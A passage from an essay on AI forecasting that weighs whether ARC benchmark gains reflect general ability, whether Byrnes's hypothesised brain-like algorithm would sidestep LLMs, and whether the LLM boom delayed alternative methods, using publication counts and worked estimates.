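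The other reading is that developers raised the score by training for the test, without adding general ability. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the early version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. In December 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right ARC colours for the numbers in its reasoning, although the test had given it only numbers and hadn't mentioned ARC, so the model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also generate any number of similar puzzles and reward a model for solving them, which comes close to producing skill through practice data instead of general ability.

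The drop from one test to the next fits the second reading too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. A person who is good at the grids has little trouble with the games. The penalty for wasted moves explains some of this drop, but a system with a general ability to learn new rules should have done much better.

However, low scores on a new test are less informative than they look, because the designers choose problems that current systems fail. If they had found that Opus 4.6 could play the games, they would have made different ones. So the first scores would be close to zero whether or not the systems had become more general since the last test. Chollet has a better criterion, which is whether designers can still find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. They still could in March 2026. If they become unable to, that will be much stronger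 evidence than a high score on any one test.

It also matters whether the three tests count as separate evidence, as in the tennis problem. Suppose the method with a 20% chance of going all the way passes all three tests, and half of dead ends pass each one. If the tests are independent, only one dead end in eight passes all three, and the method's chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 67%. But if every dead end that passes the first test also passes the other two, the second and third passes add nothing, and the chance stays at 33%, where it was after the first pass. The ARC tests share a designer and a basic idea, so the true chance is probably between these two figures.

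The readings also overlap. Someone who practises thousands of different puzzles may become better at puzzles in general, and perhaps at some other things. Training aimed at a test can therefore produce a real ability, broader than the test but much narrower than general intelligence.

The fall in cost is some evidence for the first reading. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, so a high score that takes enormous effort should count for less. ARC Prize estimated that the early o3 cost about $200 per puzzle for its 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3.1 Pro got its 98% for $0.52 per puzzle. But these figures leave out the cost of training, which would include any practice for the test.

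A more direct check is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues did this with simple ARC-like puzzles. Given the puzzles as text, some models produced as many correct grids as people did, but their stated rules relied on surface shortcuts more often than people's did. This supports the second reading for the models of that time, though not conclusively, since a model's stated rule may differ from the process that produced its answer.

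Researchers could also change details of a puzzle that shouldn't matter, such as whether its colours are written as digits or letters. A model that solves the puzzle with digits but fails with letters has learned something about the format. Researchers could also test whether systems that improve on ARC improve on tasks that nobody trains for, such as learning unfamiliar office software over several weeks. A system that improved only on grids and games would fit the second reading.

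The clearest experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with everything that resembles ARC and once without it. If the second copy scored nearly as well, the ability must have come from the rest of its training, and critics would have to look elsewhere for a limit on what current methods can do. If its score fell back towards that of older models, most of the rise came from training on ARC-like material. Only the companies that train the largest models could afford this experiment, and they have little reason to pay for a result that might make their scores look worse.

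## The possibility of a simple algorithm that owes little to current work

LeCun, Chollet, Sutton and Marcus would all keep some part of deep learning, but Steven Byrnes expects a bigger break. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that general AI will run on a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet and that will overtake LLMs very suddenly. ("Foom" is slang for a fast jump in AI ability.) If he is right, general AI and LLMs may still have a common ancestor, as Alexander says, but hardly anything specific to LLMs will matter for general AI.

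His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units that start out random and learn vision, language, movement and everything else.
2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, so the algorithm can't be too complicated.
3. LLMs don't have this algorithm. They get almost all their ability from imitating human text.
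4. So general AI will probably come from a very different algorithm.

Byrnes adds that the brain has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet people have since used it to invent farming, science and computers. He therefore expects a general AI to be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help.

He believes LLMs will never do this, but he doesn't argue for that claim. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he explains that he keeps his ideas about what powerful AI needs to himself because publishing them might bring dangerous AI sooner. That is a respectable reason, but it means readers can't check the most important part of his case.

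### Byrnes's guesses

A new algorithm would have its own relation between compute and performance. LSTMs and transformers already improve at different rates as they get more compute, and Byrnes expects the next method to differ from both by much more. He therefore thinks that forecasts based on LLM training runs tell us nothing about what it will need. These are his guesses from *Foom & Doom 1*:

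| | LLMs | The new method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | About 1,000 times less |
| Hardware for training | A large data centre | About one gaming graphics card |
| Work between "seemingly irrelevant" and superhuman | Millions of person-years | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | Not given | 0 to 2 years |

The "millions" are his interpretation of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which LLMs develop into superhuman AI. He uses "superhuman" to mean much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field.

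Byrnes expects the last step to be short because the new method won't begin by imitating people. Imitation makes LLMs useful quickly, but he thinks they become much harder to improve once they have absorbed what people know. A system that starts from nothing has to work out everything for itself, so reaching human understanding is most of the job. After that, it can keep improving with the same algorithm by using more artificial neurons, faster chips and many copies. He compares this to AlphaZero, which learned several board games the way AlphaGo Zero had learned Go.

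Byrnes acknowledges that his numbers are rough. He doesn't defend the compute estimate in the post, and he introduces his estimate of person-years with "I dunno".

Byrnes's estimates are also only roughly consistent with one another. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a gaming card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second more than six years. Byrnes expects training on one card to take "many months", which would require an algorithm that uses several thousand times less compute than GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use around ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. At 40% of their top speed, ten H100s would take about eight weeks to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP, whereas he guesses a couple of weeks. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty about the algorithm itself. On any of these figures, a university group could afford the training run.

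### Getting better without becoming general

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would reach a plateau, but in June 2026 he added a note to his 2023 post saying he regretted the word. He points out that chess engines haven't reached a plateau. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but none of them is going to take over the world. On a test with half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, chess engines would get stuck at 50%, however strong their chess became. Similarly, LLMs might keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that general AI needs.

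The comparison removes a contradiction from his view, but it is a poor description of LLMs. Nobody has got a chess engine to answer a legal question, whereas LLMs are used for many tasks that their developers didn't plan for. The note also makes his view harder to test, since almost any new success could count as an improvement that his view allows.

Coding agents have become much more capable since Byrnes published his argument. In a February 2026 interview, he said he hadn't installed one but believed the reports. He supposed that today's LLMs would have surprised him if he had been forced to make a prediction earlier, but his main view hadn't changed. He attributed their success in coding to the enormous amount of code online and the billions of dollars a year that he believes AI companies spend on special training data and practice tasks. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a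 strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would still be better at using it than Claude Code.

That is a good test because somebody could run it. His other example is much harder to check. Over thousands of years, with no outside help, people invented language, science and a world economy. Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed box could do anything similar, because they would have to keep adding new knowledge to their weights and building on what they had already added. Today they keep most of what they discover in the text they are working on. This is the problem of continual learning, which Yarrow and Sutton also consider unsolved.

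LLMs have since produced new results in mathematics. Byrnes replies, in a discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), that mathematicians with the right background can understand such a result quickly. He compares this to learning somebody's name, and contrasts it with the years a teenager needs to get from a first course in number theory to the research frontier. The difference is real, but he has raised his standard a great deal if an AI system now has to match 200 years of number theory. He also admits that he finds it tricky to derive concrete predictions from the limit he believes in.

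### How much LLMs owe to imitation

Premise 3 is easier to check than the claim about a permanent limit. An LLM learning to predict text gets a correction at every word. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns.

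Byrnes's other evidence is that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so nothing in it keeps the steps leading there in good English. If it had changed the models deeply, Byrnes argues, their reasoning would look more like random words by now. Companies also continue to buy human-written examples. This fits Millidge's view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

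Commenters reasonably objected that readable reasoning may only show that language is an efficient way to think, or that a transformer has few other places to keep its intermediate results. They also noted that some information matters far more than the rest. For example, a model learns from text which pastry a bakery is known for, and it may learn from reinforcement learning when to give up on a bad approach. The fact about the bakery might take up more space in its weights, but we care much more about the skill.

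One of Byrnes's own examples shows how much a small change can do. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, it will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Byrnes rightly says this isn't a genuinely new way to solve the problem, but the training has made a useless model useful.

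LLMs plausibly get most of their knowledge from imitation, but it doesn't follow that they can't go beyond the people they imitate. To show that they can't, Byrnes needs the argument he isn't willing to publish.

### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that a far better method would be worth a fortune, so somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano and concedes that technologies with such profit potential rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years earlier. But he gives some counterexamples: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million prize, whose proof might still turn out to be short and elegant.

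The suitcase and the bat don't help Byrnes much, because few people were looking for a better suitcase or bat, while thousands of researchers have looked for better learning algorithms. Nuclear chain reactions are a closer match. Physicists couldn't have produced one before they understood the nucleus, and Byrnes suggests that some similar gap in understanding is holding up the next AI method. But Enrico Fermi's team produced a chain reaction only four years after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in 1938. If ideas tend to come soon after the things they depend on, it matters what the missing algorithm depends on. Byrnes's argument would be stronger if it depends on cheap compute, because small laboratories have had that for only a few years.

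The failure to find the algorithm also counts less against its existence if it is hard to find. If researchers had a 20% chance of finding it each year, they would have only about a 1% chance of failing for 20 years in a row, so such a failure would be strong evidence against it. If the yearly chance were 5%, they would have a 36% chance of failing for that long, and the evidence would be weak. A yearly chance of 5% would also fit reasonably well with Byrnes's guess that the new method is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

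He has another explanation for why nobody has noticed any progress. In the February interview he said that someone who invents a heat tile for a rocket hasn't improved aeroplanes, and may have nothing to sell. Similarly, a part of the new algorithm might not improve LLMs, so people who work on LLMs would ignore it. This could be true, but the same explanation would apply equally well to the many ideas that people rightly ignore.

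### How complicated the brain is

The size of the genome only loosely limits how complex the brain's learning algorithm can be. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each is one of four, so it holds about 750 megabytes, enough for a computer program of nearly 20 million lines. Even if only 1% of it described how the brain learns, there would be room for almost 200,000 lines, while a programmer can write the training procedure for a small LLM in a few hundred. Premise 2 rules out a design in which the genome stores most of what an adult knows, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is simple.

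One comment under *Foom & Doom 1* imagines that the brain relies on 20 separate innovations. Because evolution works in small steps, each would probably have been useful before the next one arrived. Researchers who discovered them one at a time would then get gradually better systems and have plenty of warning.

Another commenter replied that engineers might copy the parts in a different order. People developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes says much the same about the brain. He accepts that early versions will be worse, but thinks that until those versions are nearly complete, they won't do anything impressive that LLMs can't. This claim is similar to Goertzel's about his ten components, and just as hard to test.

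LLMs might also resemble the cortex more than Byrnes thinks. One comment quotes Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, as saying that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, the mechanisms LLMs lack might be those of older parts of the brain, such as the circuits that handle reward, and general AI could be an LLM with some additions. Byrnes answers that LLM researchers already know about those mechanisms and use them where they help, so the missing part must be in the cortex.

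It's hard to see how either side can be confident. Byrnes himself says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If nobody knows how the cortex works, nobody can be sure whether LLMs work differently in the ways that matter.

### What an early version would look like

The most detailed reply to Byrnes appears to come from Ryan Greenblatt, whose ARC programs came up earlier. He expects the new method to start out much less efficient than it will eventually be. A version that needs 1,000 times more compute than the brain would be useless on a gaming card, but a company with a large data centre could run it. He expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train superhuman AI on a gaming card.

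He also doubts that an algorithm with a simple core could be developed quickly. He says you could explain the core of a modern LLM in a 30-page guide, yet it took years of research to get this far. He estimates that even in Go, where self-play worked extremely well, a program needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled amateur's level to far above the best players.

If Greenblatt is right, LLM work contributes much more than Byrnes allows. The first version of the new algorithm would need the data centres. Companies could also combine the algorithm with an LLM, or train it partly on human text, to get good results sooner.

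Byrnes thinks that imitation would interfere with learning. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. If her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would probably learn less. Greenblatt replies that the new system doesn't have to use human examples the way people do, as long as it gets some benefit from them.

The history of Go partly supports both of them. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, as Byrnes would expect. But the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games, had beaten Lee Sedol the year before. If general AI follows the same pattern, the pure version will be better, but the hybrid will come first, and LLM research will have helped to build it.

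Byrnes wasn't persuaded. He later studied how LLMs had become more efficient and concluded in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the gains depend on LLMs' need for huge amounts of data and compute. He argues that a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share that need, so we shouldn't expect it to go through the same long series of improvements.

### The price of a human lifetime

Testing a brain-like algorithm properly may require about as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates this at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and says that much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost only $30,000 in five years.

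The present price is about right, if slightly optimistic. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that speed, the calculation takes about 208,000 chip-hours, which comes to $417,000 at a rent of $2 an hour and $208,000 at $1. The forecast is more optimistic, because it requires a dollar to buy 46% more calculation every year. Epoch AI has estimated a rise of about 30% a year for AI chips, which would bring $200,000 down to about $54,000 over the same period.

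The amount of computation needed is much less certain than the price. In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain, but he took anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ seriously. Over 30 years, that range comes to about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the commenter's price, a single run would cost between $7,000 and $67 million.

The lifetime estimate may also be too low, because evolution has already shaped babies' brains over hundreds of millions of years. If researchers had to repeat much of evolution's search, they would need vastly more compute. The commenter gives this possibility some weight, but less than the lifetime estimate, because evolution is so inefficient. Byrnes would say that researchers can skip most of the search by studying the brain that evolution produced.

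Even so, cheap compute lets a small group run more experiments. With $20 million it could run 100 at $200,000 each, or more than 600 at $30,000. Cheaper experiments don't help anyone who has no good idea to test, but they make it more likely that somebody will recognise a good idea when one comes up.

### What would still help

Some of today's work would be useful even if Byrnes is right. He thinks the next method will come from researchers who experiment with small models and share their papers and code freely online. These researchers use chips and software libraries that the deep learning boom has made much better. Byrnes also counts LLMs as an ordinary research tool.

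Like Alexander, he points out that the next method won't have to repeat the slow work of scaling up. Besides the data centres, the field now has a large workforce trained in machine learning, parallel computing and using chips efficiently, and many of these people could switch to a new method.

The data centres would be less useful. If ten chips are enough to train general AI, a building with 100,000 of them adds little, except perhaps by letting researchers run more experiments at once. Graphics cards were first made for video games, so they are also only partly a result of LLMs. Byrnes expects some of the most useful help to come from outside machine learning. He thinks that once researchers understand the outline of how the brain learns, they can find the missing details in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written.

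Most work specific to LLMs would be worth very little. A brain-like system might read the internet to learn about the world, as people do, but it wouldn't need trillions of words of carefully filtered text, model answers from paid experts, or tricks for training a transformer across thousands of chips.

In the earlier formula, t would be small but above zero. Say a piece of LLM research would save two years if LLMs became general AI, and a tenth of that saving would carry over to Byrnes's algorithm. The research would then bring general AI about ten weeks closer. But if it also kept the people who might find the new algorithm busy for three months, general AI would arrive later than it would have without the research.

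## Whether success with one method delays the others

François Chollet has claimed a much larger loss than three months. In June 2024, when he and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had "set back progress towards AGI" by "probably like 5-10 years" (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). His reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had started a wave of excitement about LLMs that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chollet called LLMs an off-ramp on the path to AGI.

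Chollet added that in 2015 or 2016 about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. The factor of a thousand looks exaggerated, at least for researchers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* that the number of papers accepted by five leading AI conferences rose about sixfold, from 2,445 in 2017 to 14,399 in 2024. Chollet also didn't say how he measured the rate of progress.

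### How the estimate has aged

In 2025 Chollet reportedly cut his estimate of the time until general AI from about ten years to about five. His main reason was that the newest models could adapt to problems they hadn't seen before, instead of only applying memorised patterns. This was a fair change of mind, because he had told Patel in 2024 that many clear cases of such adaptation would make him reconsider LLMs. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of a 2026 podcast, gives his forecast as 2030.

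Chollet's revised forecast is hard to reconcile with his claim about delay. If general AI arrives in 2030 and OpenAI delayed it by ten years, it would otherwise have arrived in 2020. But ChatGPT, which started the excitement, came out later, in November 2022, and the GPT-4 report that Knoop cited as an example of secrecy came out in March 2023. Even with a delay of only five years, general AI would otherwise have arrived by 2025. Chollet offered his 2024 estimate of the delay casually and may no longer hold it. OpenAI, which he blamed for the delay, also built o1 and o3, the reasoning models that began the change that led him to shorten his forecast.

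His complaint about secrecy is easier to check than his complaint about attention. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, along with a description of its training. In that case secrecy delayed other laboratories by months at most. Nobody can check this for ideas that a company tried and never mentioned. Chollet said that the big laboratories had tested their models on ARC, got bad results and kept quiet about them. If so, they hid the kind of failure that might send people looking for other methods.

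### LeCun's detour

LeCun makes a similar complaint without putting a number on it. In January 2026, he warned that the emphasis on LLMs risks stalling the development of genuinely intelligent systems, according to a summary by NYU (2026), where he is a professor. In a talk at Brown University that spring, he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). At a conference later that year, he argued that the whole LLM era is a detour, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

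Even if LLMs are a dead end, they delay general AI, and so are a detour, only if the people and money spent on them would otherwise have gone into something that leads to it, rather than into web search or advertising. LeCun's evidence is mostly about whether LLMs are a dead end. He points out, for example, that they can pass the bar exam but can't make sense of video or industrial sensors.

He also tries to reduce the diversion. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses a talk in Paris in which he advised researchers not to work on LLMs. He gave students the same advice in May 2024, saying that large companies controlled LLMs and that students had nothing to contribute. If students agree, the size of the LLM industry could push some of them towards other methods.

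### Why a lead tends to grow

In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how a technology's early lead can become permanent. In the model, people take turns choosing between two technologies. Each person starts with a preference, but each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns.

Suppose new researchers choose between LLMs and world models. Half prefer LLMs and half prefer world models, in both cases by 5 points. Every researcher already working on a method makes it 0.1 points more attractive to newcomers, who have more code to reuse and more colleagues to learn from. Once one method leads by more than 50 researchers, its lead outweighs any newcomer's preference, so all later arrivals join it. If researchers arrive in random order, this takes about 2,600 arrivals on average, and the two methods are equally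 likely to win. The winner may not be the method that would have been better in the long run.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, apply this idea to deep learning. Once it had the right chips, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers and made it even more attractive. They also describe a model by Daron Acemoglu in which most of the benefits of keeping an alternative technology alive go to people other than the researchers who work on it. Researchers therefore have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even when everyone would be better off if some of them worked on the alternative.

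Arthur's model probably overstates how permanent a lead is in research. A scientist can gain by working where few others do, since there is more left to discover. Researchers can also switch to a new method if its advantage is large enough, as they did with deep learning in image recognition after 2012.

### The hardware lottery

Chips can also favour one method over another. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

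Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Most of the specialised AI machines of the period were suited to logic programs written in Lisp or Prolog. Graphics cards solved the problem almost by accident. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

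Hooker calls this period the "lost decades", and it is the best historical evidence for a delay of many years. But diversion explains only part of the delay. The success of logic programs drew chip designers towards Lisp, which may have delayed neural networks somewhat. Neural networks mostly had to wait for cheap parallel computing, and parallel hardware would have been expensive to build in 1990 even if nobody had written an expert system.

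Hooker worries that the same thing is happening now, this time in favor of neural networks. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design chips for methods that are already commercially successful. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics cards and Google's AI chips. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea like this would have succeeded with different hardware.

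*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to generative AI. Chips designed for transformers might lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which starts with a rough version of a whole passage and refines it, instead of writing one word after another. But concentrating on methods that suit existing hardware can also speed up progress, according to the same paper. At least one large company hadn't neglected text diffusion, since Google announced an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025.

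The hardware lottery matters more for some alternatives than for others. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers and runs well on today's chips. Chollet's program search has to try many different short programs, each with its own steps, and graphics cards are much worse at that than at multiplying matrices.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A method can lose most of its share of the field's money and people and still have more of both than before. The critics mostly say that nearly all the money, or nearly everyone, is going to LLMs, which doesn't show whether other methods have less to work with.

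Suppose AI research gets $100 million a year, and half of it goes to alternatives to the leading method. If a boom multiplies the total by ten while the alternatives' share falls to 10%, their funding still doubles, from $50 million to $100 million. A tenfold boom increases funding for alternatives as long as they keep more than a tenth of their old share, which here means more than 5% of the total.

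This reply fails if the alternatives are short of researchers rather than money. Suppose 1,000 people can make real progress on a new method, and a boom can't quickly produce more. If the share of them working on alternatives falls from 50% to 10%, their number falls from 500 to 100. If research output is proportional to the square root of money times people, twice the money and a fifth of the people multiply output by √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63, so work on the alternatives goes about 37% more slowly.

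The boom may also raise prices. If the cost of hiring a researcher or renting a chip triples, a doubled budget buys only two thirds as much as before. Alternative methods also need reviewers who take their papers seriously. In Patel's interview, Chollet said that a test becomes popular only when existing techniques can already make some progress on it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that shared tools and benchmarks give LLMs momentum and narrow the search for alternatives.

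Whether talent is the scarce input depends partly on where researchers go. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 3.7 million computer scientists from 1990 to 2025. These scientists changed fields 918,862 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI. The people most likely to move into AI were fairly well established, at about the 82nd percentile for earlier publications, so AI wasn't just attracting people with little to lose.

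These figures are weaker evidence about LLMs than they seem. The study divides computer science into AI, systems and theory, so a database expert who starts building world models counts as moving into AI. The 54% is also less lopsided than it sounds, because a field could receive half of all moves without gaining anyone. For example, a researcher who alternates between AI and systems makes as many moves in one direction as in the other. AI did gain people every year, but some of them may now be working on the alternatives to LLMs that critics want.

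Peer review could hold the alternatives back even if enough people worked on them. Several large conferences, including ICLR and ICML, now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom were very prolific. The more strongly a scientist's share of reviewing depended on how many papers they submitted, the more the accepted papers clustered around the prolific authors' tastes. Lu and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand and offer it as an illustration of what could happen, not a prediction.

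### What the publication counts show

Khanbayov and Kurban provide a real case of share and amount. They extracted keywords from papers at five conferences and counted those that included the phrase "language model":

| Accepted papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,733 | 12,121 | 19,800 |
| "Language model" among the keywords | under 340 | 944 | 3,720 |
| All others | over 8,390 | 11,177 | 16,080 |

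The share of other papers fell from at least 96% to 81%, but their number nearly doubled. Among the alternatives, papers on world models rose from 4 in 2023 to 40 in 2025, and those on state space models, the family that includes Mamba, rose from 3 to 42. Reinforcement learning grew every year from 2017 to 2025, and faster at the end, perhaps because LLM developers had started to use it. If so, the boom brought people to an older method.

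Keywords miss many papers that rely on LLMs, though. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs, used a language model to classify papers and found that over 75% of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) papers it collected had to do with LLMs by late 2024. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that LLM papers made up over 60% of papers at language conferences in 2024, but only around 20% at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS.

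Suppose the true share of papers about LLMs in 2024 was 75% at the ACL conference and 20% at the other four. LLMs would then account for about 31% of that year's 14,399 papers. That leaves roughly 10,000 papers on other topics, more than all 8,733 papers in 2022. In language research, however, the number of papers on other topics would have fallen along with their share. ACL accepted 1,651 papers in 2022, few of them about LLMs, but only about 690 of its 2,755 papers in 2024 would have been on other topics.

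A fairer comparison is with how much other work there would have been without the boom. From 2020 to 2022, the total number of accepted papers grew by about 17% a year. If that growth had continued, the conferences would have accepted about 11,900 papers in 2024, so by the broad definition of LLM research, other work was 16% below its earlier trend that year. By the keyword count, it was 15% above the trend in 2025. The evidence for diversion depends on whether a paper that uses an LLM to study something else counts as LLM research.

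The papers counted as "other" also don't all use a different method. Over 2,000 of the 16,080 "other" papers in 2025 were about diffusion models, which are deep networks that mostly generate images, and many more used deep learning in some form. Someone like Sutton, who wants a learner that never stops learning, would count most of that work as part of the leading method.

Measures of variety are less encouraging than counts of papers. Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI preprints had stopped growing before ChatGPT was released, and that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Lu and colleagues measured how unequally computer science papers were spread over keywords, on a scale where 0 means complete equality. The figure was steady for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, to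 0.33 in 2025.

They also argue that breakthroughs use up ideas. They count a noun as an idea if it appears in at least ten papers in two successive years, and as a dead idea once it has been missing for three years. After AlexNet and again after the transformer, the number of living ideas rose towards a new, higher ceiling and then dropped below it, more sharply the second time. The drop after LLMs seems to have begun even sooner, though they caution that there are too few years of data to be sure.

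If that is right, a boom leaves alternatives short of people and also reduces the variety of ideas that researchers could combine into the next method. But nouns are only a rough proxy for ideas. Researchers who stop writing "phoneme" because a speech system no longer needs phonemes may not have lost anything useful. And since each breakthrough raised the ceiling, a field that has fallen below it may still have more ideas than it had before the boom.

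### Alternatives on the shelf

Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that laboratories don't need to pursue alternatives now because they already have various proposals "lying around". If scaling LLMs stops producing gains, he expects only a few months of confusion while laboratories try these proposals.

Alexander gives no figures for what laboratories spend on such proposals, but some of the projects are public. Besides its text diffusion model, Google has Genie 3, a 2025 world model that turns a description into a scene the user can move around in. Meta published V-JEPA 2 while LeCun still worked there. These examples don't show how many people work on the projects or how much compute they get.

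New companies have also raised money for other methods without waiting for LLMs to fail. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, which is tiny next to the industry's hundreds of billions. But it is about eight times the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI says it received as a non-profit, which paid for its early research. AMI Labs has to pay much higher salaries than OpenAI did then, so the difference in what the money can buy is smaller.

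Other cases are harder to classify. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, has raised $3 billion for his company Safe Superintelligence, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In the interview, he said that the age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow. The company has revealed very little about its work, so we can't tell whether its money is going to a different method. Chollet's laboratory Ndea clearly has a different method, but Summify reports that he gives it only a 10–15% chance of success.

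History supports part of Alexander's reply. Convolutional networks had existed since 1989, and the field adopted them within two years of AlexNet's win in 2012. But work on them had continued until then partly because someone funded it. From 2004, the Canadian research institute CIFAR supported a small network of researchers around Hinton that included LeCun and Bengio. Some funding was necessary, but a modest amount was enough, however small its share of AI research.

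Alexander's proposals would also have to be nearly ready. A laboratory can test a finished design in a few months, but if general AI still needs continual learning and nobody has solved it, there is no finished design to test.

Laboratories may also never see a reason to switch methods. Alexander writes that they won't risk new methods while scaling LLMs still produces results. Suppose Byrnes is right that LLMs can keep improving, like chess engines, without becoming general. Each new model would then sell well enough to justify the next one, and proposals for other methods would go untried. The delay would last as long as improving LLMs remained profitable, unless outsiders such as AMI Labs succeeded first.

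### Putting a number on the delay

Chollet's estimated delay of five to ten years must include time that researchers had not yet lost when he gave the interview. ChatGPT had been out for about 18 months, so even if all work on alternatives had stopped on the day of its release, researchers would have lost only that much time, or four years counting from GPT-3.

The number makes more sense if he was comparing the real world with one in which the alternatives had received the money that went to LLMs. If that money had made the alternatives progress five times as fast, they would have made seven and a half years' worth of progress in those 18 months, six years more than at their old speed. Summify reports that he still thinks similar resources could produce comparable breakthroughs with other methods, such as genetic algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection. But investors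 spent so much on LLMs because LLMs already worked and had millions of users. Without that success, most of the money might not have gone into AI at all.

The estimated delay is smaller if we compare the real world with one in which the boom never happened. In the earlier example, work on alternatives slowed to 63% of its former speed. Four years at that speed, from the end of 2022 to the end of 2026, would have delayed the alternatives by about a year and a half. That could be the value of d, the diversion term in the earlier formula, but the example's figures are invented. The 16% shortfall in other papers, by contrast, is estimated from real counts. If it lasted for the same four years and progress was proportional to the number of papers, the delay would be about eight months. Based on the keyword count, there would be no delay.

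None of these calculations gives a delay close to five years, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Klinger and colleagues convert the narrowing they found into years of delay. Chollet's figure is an expert's guess without quantitative support. It could still be right if general AI depends on one unusual idea and the person who would have had it is now working on chatbots, but that kind of loss wouldn't show up in counts of papers and dollars.

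## AI systems as tools for finding the next method

LLMs might make up for any delay they caused by doing some of the research themselves. The argument goes like this:

1. Current AI systems speed up AI research.
2. The speed-up extends to finding new methods, as well as improving the present one.
3. Research effort is what limits how soon somebody finds the next method.
4. So current systems bring the next method closer, even if it doesn't resemble them at all.

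This argument doesn't depend on how much of today's technology the next method would reuse, so it could hold even if Byrnes is right about his brain-like algorithm. But each premise can fail separately. An AI system that was brilliant at programming and nothing else would satisfy premise 1 but might not satisfy premise 2. Premise 3 would be false if the next method first required a discovery in neuroscience.

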